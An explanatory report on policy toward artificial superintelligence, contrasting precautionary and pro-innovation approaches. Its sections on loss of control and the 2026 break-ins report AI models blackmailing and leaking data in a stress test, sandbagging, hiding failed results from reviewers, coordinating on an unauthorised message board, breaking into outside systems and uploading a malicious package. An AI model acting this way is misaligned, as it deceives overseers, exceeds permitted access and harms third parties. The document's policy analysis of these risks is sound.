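# Pro-innovation and precautionary approaches to artificial superintelligence policy

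## What superintelligence is and what governments are deciding

Artificial superintelligence, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms all humans across essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several companies are trying to, and governments disagree about how to respond. Under a pro-innovation approach, the state permits and funds AI development by default and regulates when someone shows a specific harm. Under a precautionary approach, the state restricts a potentially catastrophic activity before anyone has proved harm, and asks developers to show that it is safe. "Catastrophic" here means harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

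### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence on a single scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They rate a system on its performance, meaning how it compares at a task with people who have the relevant skill, and on its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. They do not require physical abilities, and they rate what a system can do regardless of how it works internally or whether anyone has put it to use.

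| Level | Performance | Narrow examples (2023) | General system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | Expert AGI |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | Exceptional AGI |
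| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | Superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues think level 2, Competent AGI, best matches most earlier definitions of AGI. Superintelligence is level 5, and a system at that level might also do things no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench (non-party) peer, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that this scale contains the best definition of superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). He pointed out that AlphaFold is already a superhuman narrow AI. A country can therefore have better-than-human AI for a branch of medicine or chemistry without having superintelligence.

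Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that a general system must master on their scale or set the share it must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but below 100%. A system's rating also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Few people in such a sample could draft a contract or read an X-ray, so a system could beat 99% of them at either task and still do worse than an ordinary professional.

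Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They propose profiling AI systems across all ten, because a system is often very strong in one faculty and weak in another. But they found large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and they argue that the lack of a clear measure makes it harder for policymakers to govern the technology. A regulator trying to certify a system as "level 4" today would have no agreed test.

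### Why the definition matters to a law

A blurred boundary is a much bigger problem in a criminal statute than in research. One example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that matches humans across such a range is AGI, so a ban in those terms would cover level 2 as well as level 5.

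*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the same ban more narrowly, as covering a system that outperforms humans cognitively in most domains or tasks. That is still a lower bar than outperforming every human at essentially everything. If the comparison is with an average adult, a system could meet the definition while specialists remained better than it in their own fields. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, so a developer would want to know which comparison a court would use.

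Sanders and Casar also included a second test, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test addresses the danger directly and needs no human baseline, but nobody can safely run the full experiment, so regulators would have to infer the ability from partial evidence. The bill's separate, temporary pause on "advanced" AI is based on compute, the specialised chips and processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. It would apply to any system whose training took 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations). Developers can estimate that number before training starts, when there is no system whose abilities could be tested. But compute only roughly predicts what a system will be able to do, and a threshold like this covers systems well short of superintelligence.

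Another American bill has a third kind of definition. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a programme to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. This definition, too, covers AGI, because it includes systems that only match human cognition.

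American usage has since become more confusing. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order does not change the statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. An email spam filter would meet this definition. Readers of later US government documents therefore have to check which meaning the author intends.

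### What AI can do in December 2026

In January 2026 Tarassenko rated general AI at level 1, as Morris and colleagues had rated ChatGPT in September 2023, and said the next generation of models would probably reach level 2. The level 1 rating is now hard to defend. The abilities most relevant to the dispute about superintelligence are working for long stretches without human help and doing AI research, and both improved quickly during the year. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. OpenAI reports that for every day one of its researchers works, the researcher directs an average of almost six eight-hour days of work by agents, up from half a day at the start of 2026. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German-language blog post, OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help.

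*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI led 26% of research and development work at Anthropic, another leading developer, in August, up from under 1% in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before because of such work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has rated "High" for AI self-improvement.

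These figures come from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for dangerous behaviour. The government founded it within the science department in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, AISI also has a control team, which designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human oversight, and an alignment team, which funds research on making systems do what people intend. Tarassenko noted in January that AISI's testing relied on voluntary agreements with the companies. Ministers had said a year earlier that they meant to put the institute on a statutory footing.

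### Loss of control, misuse and recursive self-improvement

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. It can happen passively, even if the system is not hostile. The House of Lords Library describes how people might stop exercising real oversight because a system's decisions are too fast or too complex to follow, because they trust automated decisions too much, or because competitors who automate more are pulling ahead.

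Active loss of control occurs when a system works against oversight. Someone might have designed it to do so, or it might be misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways that conflict with what people intend. If a developer specifies a goal badly, the system can end up pursuing something else. In one stress test set in a fictional company, AI models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information. A misaligned system might also deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

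AISI's recent findings give that last possibility some empirical support, though they fall well short of demonstrating a loss of control. Faisal reports that AISI's testers found that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Using AI to check AI can also fail. When GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it also saw the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning).

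The House of Lords Library reported at the turn of 2026 that experts agreed AI systems were not capable of undermining human control at the time, but disagreed about whether they ever would be. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote in November that AI abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, but called this judgement highly uncertain.

Misuse is a different danger, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm. Burnham said that the speed and nature of a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Misuse does not require superintelligence. Morris and colleagues expect human actions to be the main source of risk below the Expert level of AGI, and they place most concerns about extinction at levels 4 and 5. A good deal of misuse would therefore still be possible under a ban on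 superintelligence alone.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. A model helps to design its successor, which is a better researcher and designs the next one faster. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, described the extreme case to the Lords as an "intelligence explosion", in which abilities grow too quickly for people to step in. Whether this would happen depends on whether each generation's gain in research skill outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement, and on how much chip supply and the time needed for experiments slow the process.

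AI does not yet improve itself without human involvement, since it led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August. But *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes AISI's directors as writing that such self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They are worried that AI is doing more of the development work while people are becoming less able to monitor it. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, far too many for staff to follow individually.

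### The choice

The options range from building faster, through building with conditions and building more slowly, to not building at all. The Trump administration is closest to building faster. The president has resisted calls for more government oversight (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, though he also spoke favourably of American work on testing models.

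Burnham's position belongs under "build with conditions". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he calls for international agreement on four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

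Some in the field use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing development without stopping it. The strictest proposals are a permanent ban and a moratorium, which is an agreed stop to a defined activity for a fixed time or until set conditions are met. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined a call for a prohibition that would be lifted only if there were broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted this call in a draft of another bill.

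"Pro-innovation" and "precautionary" each cover part of this scale, and the boundary between them is in the middle of "build with conditions". A government that lets companies train and sell what they like, and penalises them for harm it can demonstrate, is on the pro-innovation side. Requiring a licence before training begins is precautionary, even if the government grants nearly every licence, because it moves the burden of proof to the developer.

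Many people hold mixed positions. Lord Hunt, who opened the January debate by asking about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence, said he was "no Luddite" and congratulated the government on a scheme to bring AI experts into public services. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Neither "pro-innovation" nor "precautionary" is a good label for someone who thinks a pause would be wise if everyone joined but useless otherwise.

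The frontier companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide what to train and hold much of the evidence about it. The US government has the most direct legal power over them. The Chinese government has that power over their main foreign rivals, so any worldwide limit would need its consent. Nearly every state is represented at the United Nations, whose Security Council discussed AI and international security in September 2026. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20, a group of large economies, during Britain's presidency in 2027. The nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence and has the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians.

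These actors often argue about three decisions as if they were one. The first is whether to use today's AI, for example in hospitals and public offices. The second is whether to fund AI research, including research on safety. Britain's 2026 Budget, for example, allocated another £500 million to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The third is whether to build superintelligence. A government can consistently support the first two while opposing the third, and evidence that AI helps doctors read scans is not enough to decide whether anyone should build a system that outperforms all humans at everything.

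These decisions affect one another, though. The general-purpose models that a ministry might buy come from the same companies that are trying to build superintelligence, and its payments help finance that work. When OpenAI's researchers direct agents to develop the next model, they are using today's AI to build its successor. A government that wanted to permit all uses of current systems while forbidding superintelligence would have to specify what it permits inside the laboratories.

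## The precautionary principle and its use for superintelligence

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a serious threat before scientists have settled whether it is real. It comes from environmental policy. Germany based its own on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) counted versions of the principle in at least fourteen international documents. Much of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

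### Three versions

The weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not require any particular measure, so a government could respect it and still decide that a proposed measure costs too much.

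The strong version is the Wingspread Statement. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew it up in 1998 at a conference convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if some cause-and-effect links are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein points out in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the statement also drops the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible.

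The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that shifting the burden of proof requires a developer to show safety to some threshold, where previously an opponent had to show harm to some threshold. It rejects the interpretation, sometimes made by critics, that the developer must prove safety with absolute certainty. Having to demonstrate safety gives a company a reason to study its product, which it has a reason to avoid if it may sell until somebody proves harm.

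A third version applies only to catastrophes. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, but adds that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. This version suits superintelligence best, because a government can adopt it without treating every chatbot or hiring tool as a potential catastrophe.

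All three have the same structure, which the philosopher of science Daniel Steel describes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* as a "tripod": a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. If a threat is bad enough and the evidence for it is good enough, the decision-maker should take the precaution. Each part can be stricter or looser, so people who all say they support "precaution" can want very different policies.

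| Version | Threshold of harm | Threshold of evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures |
| Strong (Wingspread) | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not yet established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Catastrophe only | Catastrophic outcomes | A credible threat, even if nobody can state its probability | Special precautions against the worst case |

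Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and on precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how large the risk is. Their legal premise is also open to dispute, because the principle's exact scope in international law is unsettled. Even if they are right, governments would have a duty to regulate AI development, which falls short of a duty to stop it.

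### The argument for waiting

The precautionary case against building superintelligence now can be set out as follows.

1. If people lost control of a superintelligence, the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible.
2. There is credible evidence that this could happen.
3. Nobody can yet show that people would be able to control such a system.
4. An activity that carries a credible threat of irreversible catastrophe should not go ahead until its developers can show that they can control it.
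5. Therefore the development of superintelligence should wait.

The conclusion does not follow without the fourth premise, which is easy to leave out. This premise combines the catastrophe-only version of the principle with Wingspread's burden of proof. The Rio version is too weak to support the conclusion, because a government could satisfy it by funding more testing.

### Whether the harm would be irreversible

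Extinction is irreversible on any definition, but other outcomes are less clear. A country whose officials relied on AI decisions they could not understand would have lost some control, but it might regain it over several years. In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neil Manson complained that writers on precaution leave "catastrophic" and "irreversible" undefined, and that Steel seems to mean damage that takes a long time to recover from. Plenty of ordinary economic change would count as irreversible in that sense. The premise is easiest to defend when it covers only extinction and a permanent loss of control.

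Irreversibility also matters for timing. Sunstein borrows the idea of an option from finance: when a harm cannot be undone and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, it is worth giving something up to keep the ability to prevent it later. A society that waits ten years can still build superintelligence, but it may be unable to go back once it has. Sunstein also warns that precautions can cause irreversible harms of their own. During a delay, for example, people could die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Humanity could still change course after those deaths, but not after its own extinction.

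### Expert estimates of catastrophe

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in major AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median estimate of 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

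The wording made only a modest difference. AI Impacts assigned three variants of the question at random, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% or 10% for each. Another question is closer to superintelligence, because it asked researchers to assume that someone had built AI able to outperform humans at all tasks. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), reports that on that assumption, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction.

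Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. About one in seven of those invited took part, and people who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to answer. But even if everyone who did not take part thought there was no risk at all, roughly one in twenty of those invited would still have put the risk at 10% or more.

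A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), appears to point the other way. It collected answers from 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are, so they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. Most (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. The response rate was 7.6%, so this sample was selective too.

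The two surveys are compatible, because a person's top worry is a poor guide to how likely they think a given risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well worry most about criminals, who are already doing harm. Both surveys predate the AI agents of 2026.

Other estimates vary with who is asked. People polled before a public event at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes much of the gap with researchers to self-selection by the audience. Kauk notes that estimates from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, differ from those of specialists by a factor of about ten. Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10%, but thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written, including the expert polls. The answers are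 therefore not independent evidence. Even the specialists may not have studied the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

How much these figures prove depends on the threshold of evidence. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the principle agree on one point, that the threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. The surveys meet that standard, because a danger is hard to dismiss as fantasy when so many people in the field give it a probability of several per cent. They would not meet a standard that required a well-supported probability, because a range from 0% to 70% reflects ignorance more than measurement.

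### The 2026 break-ins as evidence

The break-ins of 2026 provide direct evidence of how AI agents behave. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

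Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

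In these cases, leading developers failed to contain systems well short of superintelligence. The systems pursued their goals across boundaries that their operators meant them to respect, which is part of the mechanism that people who fear a loss of control have described for years. In OpenAI's case, agents also cooperated on a large scale, which nobody had planned.

But the agents' hacking is less surprising because they were taking hacking tests. In Anthropic's cases, people had also made a configuration mistake and told the models that nothing around them was real. An agent that breaks rules to find out how it will be scored has not shown that it wants power or would resist being shut down. Both companies have since continued to correct and replace their models, so neither had lost control in the full sense. A superintelligence might be better both at working out what its operators want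 and at getting round them, and these incidents cannot show which effect would matter more. They make the danger more credible but do not establish how probable it is.

### Whether anyone can show control

The premise that nobody can yet show that they can control a superintelligence is the best supported, because it concerns the present. A developer that could not keep today's agents inside a test environment cannot guarantee the behaviour of a much more capable system. It also cannot rely heavily on good test results, because some models recognise when they are being tested.

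It is hard to decide what would count as showing control. If regulators want evidence from the finished system, developers cannot supply it without first building the thing regulators are worried about, so a requirement to wait becomes a permanent ban. If regulators accept evidence from weaker models, they have to assume that the next one will behave similarly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one compromise, in which the two sides share the burden of proof. The regulator must first produce some evidence that an activity could do serious or irreversible harm, and the developer must then supply specified information to get approval. For AI, that could mean approving each increase in ability separately, based on evidence from the last one.

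### Sunstein's objection

In his 2003 article, Sunstein rejects the strong principle because he thinks it gives no direction. Every option, including inaction, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids regulation, leaving things alone and everything in between.

Halting the development of superintelligence also carries risks. It could delay medical discoveries, and economists have tried to estimate the losses from such a delay. If only careful developers stopped, a careless one might build superintelligence first. Enforcing a worldwide halt could itself lead to conflict between states. Anyone who holds that we should do nothing that might end in catastrophe therefore has to explain why this principle does not also rule out a halt.

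Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect both probabilities and the side effects of regulation. An AI takeover is easier to picture than the deaths of unidentified patients because a cure arrived ten years late. But psychology can also lead people to take too little precaution. In 2006, Sunstein based his own catastrophe principle partly on people's failure to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.

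### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In his example, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, B is the sensible choice.

Maximin is a poor general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 units of benefit and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid a worst case that is lower by a single unit. Gardiner therefore takes conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and applies the rule only when:

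- nobody has reliable knowledge of the probabilities;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the threats are realistic.

Superintelligence meets most of these conditions. The expert estimates are too scattered to serve as reliable probabilities, extinction is unacceptable, and the threat is credible. Supporters and opponents of waiting disagree about the condition on gains. Someone who expects superintelligence to end disease and poverty cares a great deal about those gains. A defender of waiting can reply that narrow systems such as AlphaFold might provide many of the same benefits, so the relevant gain is only what superintelligence would add. The guaranteed minimum is also a problem, because waiting guarantees an acceptable future only if everyone waits, and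 a single country cannot promise that.

Minimax regret, like maximin, needs no probabilities. It selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best one could have done. Suppose waiting is worth 0, while building brings a gain *G* if control holds and a loss *L* if it fails. Under maximin, waiting is the better choice whenever *L* is above zero, however large *G* is. Under minimax regret, waiting is better only if *L* is greater than *G*, because the largest possible regret is *G* from waiting and *L* from building. If waiting merely postpones the benefits, *G* is only the benefit lost through delay, and most people would think extinction worse than that. Someone who believed that a pause would become permanent would put *G* much higher.

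Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, returns to the question, using AI as one of his examples. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%. He thinks Gardiner's rule risks being trivial, since everyone would remove a threat of catastrophe if they had to give up almost nothing to do so. Removing AI's worst cases, however, would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. A society that spent heavily to remove every hazard of this kind might also have nothing left to spend on harms that are likely but less extreme. He adds that the cases made against genetically modified crops and nuclear power on these grounds now look badly out of date.

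Yet his conclusion is closer to Gardiner's than his objections suggest. He advises regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often judge both roughly without knowing the probabilities. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when there is a genuine threat of catastrophe and it would be unwise to "wait and learn", and he names AI as a possible case.

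### Steel's tests of consistency and proportionality

Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy, because several different rules recommend precaution in the cases that meet them. The conditions therefore offer little guidance when precaution is expensive. Steel instead proposes proportionality, which means matching the remedy to the severity and plausibility of the threat, and divides it into two tests. The first, consistency, requires that a version of the principle not also recommend against the precaution it is meant to justify. The second, efficiency, requires decision-makers to prefer the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

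Steel's consistency requirement directly answers Sunstein's objection. The rule "if an activity could possibly lead to catastrophe, ban it" would prohibit superintelligence, but it would also prohibit the ban, which could possibly lead to a war or leave people without protection from a future plague. The rule therefore fails. Steel fixes a safety target, then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence at which the rule no longer contradicts itself.

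Suppose the standard is some scientific evidence of a way the catastrophe could happen. Developing superintelligence arguably meets it, given the break-ins and the findings on models that recognise tests. An agreed, well-monitored pause probably does not. Its likely harms, such as slower growth and later cures, are serious but do not amount to extinction or permanent loss of control. Steel argues similarly about climate change that a carbon tax that reduced world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050 would be expensive but not an economic catastrophe. A pause by one country alone would be harder to defend if there were good evidence that it would hand the lead to a reckless rival.

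The efficiency requirement then makes a complete halt harder to justify. If licensing, outside testing or a slower pace would meet the same safety target at lower cost, Steel's principle favours those measures. Advocates of a halt have to show that they would fail. The evidence that developers cannot yet contain or reliably test their systems strengthens the case for a halt, but it also supports restricting only particular steps, such as letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised.

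### The 14-day rule for embryo research

British law on embryo research has a limit of this kind. In 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, the government set up a committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Some people thought any experiment on a human embryo was wrong, while many scientists saw embryo research as a way to understand infertility and inherited disease. No experiment could settle the moral status of an embryo.

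The *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) recommended allowing research on human embryos under licence until 14 days after fertilisation and making later research a crime. At about that point, the embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, and can normally no longer split into twins. The committee recognised that development is continuous and that no single stage matters more than all the others, but it chose a precise limit because it thought the public needed one.

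Parliament put the rule into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 and created an authority to license each project. Researchers have to prove to the authority that they need to use embryos, but below the limit the work can go ahead. The rule probably protected research as well as restricting it. In 1985 a bill from the MP Enoch Powell to forbid embryo research won a large majority at its second reading in the Commons and failed only for lack of parliamentary time. Research under the later rules contributed to the testing of embryos for inherited diseases.

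In Steel's terms, the rule was consistent, because stopping at day 14 did not cause the kind of wrong it was meant to prevent. It also restricted little research before 2016, because until then nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for anything like 14 days. That year, teams in Britain and the United States came within a day or two of the limit. In 2024 the licensing authority backed an extension to 28 days, which shows that a precautionary limit can be reviewed as knowledge and needs change.

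A similar rule for AI would permit research up to a boundary that developers could not cross without fresh approval. That boundary would be harder to draw than the 14-day limit, which is easy to check, because AI has no clear developmental marker like the primitive streak. Training compute and the share of research done by AI are both rough indicators of danger. Warnock's committee also set its limit decades before scientists could reach it, while AI is already helping leading developers build its successors. And a laboratory that broke the 14-day rule would have wronged the embryos it was studying, whereas a single breach by a developer of superintelligence, in any country, could cause the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent.

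## The case for accelerating research and investment

People who want governments to speed up AI disagree about catastrophic risk. Some think talk of extinction is a bad idea that holds back progress. Others fear a loss of control but expect more technology of the right kind to be the best protection. These groups would write different laws, and evidence for one position may do little to support the other.

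### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, is a leading advocate of permissionless innovation. The R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* describes this as the idea that society thrives when innovators do not need approval before they create. Thierer calls the precautionary alternative the "mother, may I" approach.

An article in Communications of the ACM applies the idea to AI, recommending that governments let innovation proceed mostly unhampered and remedy or compensate for harm afterwards. A company could then train and release a model without a licence, and anyone the model injured could go to court. Thierer objects even to rules that fall well short of a ban. According to the magazine Reason, he singled out a Californian bill as especially bad. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to do some safety testing before release.

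In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Thierer accepts that many hybrid policies exist but thinks the law's starting point is the crucial issue. He expects a precautionary default to bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth, according to the Mercatus Center's summary of his book on the subject. Both approaches lack a widely accepted definition of technological harm, according to another post on the same blog (Technology Liberation Front, 2017). A government needs that definition whether it acts before or after harm occurs.

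### The proactionary principle

In *The Proactionary Principle*, the philosopher Max More (2005) proposes replacing the precautionary principle with a proactionary principle, which starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. He asks decision-makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, and to choose measures proportionate to the probability and size of the impact. The principle allows regulation that meets these criteria, but More also lists alternatives to restriction, including industry standards, self-regulation and published report cards. He fears that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone.

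More's rules for ranking threats could lead to stricter results than his language suggests. According to Econlib (2007), the rules tell regulators to prioritise more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible impacts over transient ones. These priorities conflict for superintelligence, because losing control of it would be irreversible but is far from certain. More's overall test is expected value, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A regulator who accepted the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers could apply that test and decide to restrict superintelligence.

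### Accelerationism

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argues that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, that markets direct it better than planners can, and that AI is a "universal problem solver". He lists the precautionary principle, "existential risk" and "risk management" among the bad ideas behind what he considers a sixty-year campaign against technology.

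Andreessen relies on markets to finance development and says the wealth they create also pays for basic research. He does not identify any kind of AI he would forbid, or distinguish AI that might help a doctor today from superintelligence.

### Accelerating some technologies and slowing others

Differential technology development means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggests that it may be beneficial to delay or halt technologies that increase a risk while advancing those that reduce it.

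Sandberg gives examples of each kind in *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as locks on nuclear weapons do. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the basic technology, as seat belts do. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. For AI, Sandberg thinks the clear priority is to develop methods of making powerful systems safe before those systems arrive.

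Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies partly because he doubts that bans can last. His "technology completion conjecture" holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If that is even roughly true, policy can more easily change the order in which capabilities arrive than whether they arrive. Speeding up protection also requires less agreement than a ban. A ban can fail if one developer ignores it, whereas a single funder can pay for a vaccine or a safety method that everyone then uses.

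Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a similar programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agrees with Andreessen that technology has brought enormous benefits, but argues that its direction matters as well as its speed and that AI calls for unusual care. In *d/acc* (2025), he recommends technologies that make defence easier than attack and do not concentrate power, such as open-source vaccines, air filtering and more secure software. He would build AI as tools that respond regularly to their users, and avoid highly autonomous agents.

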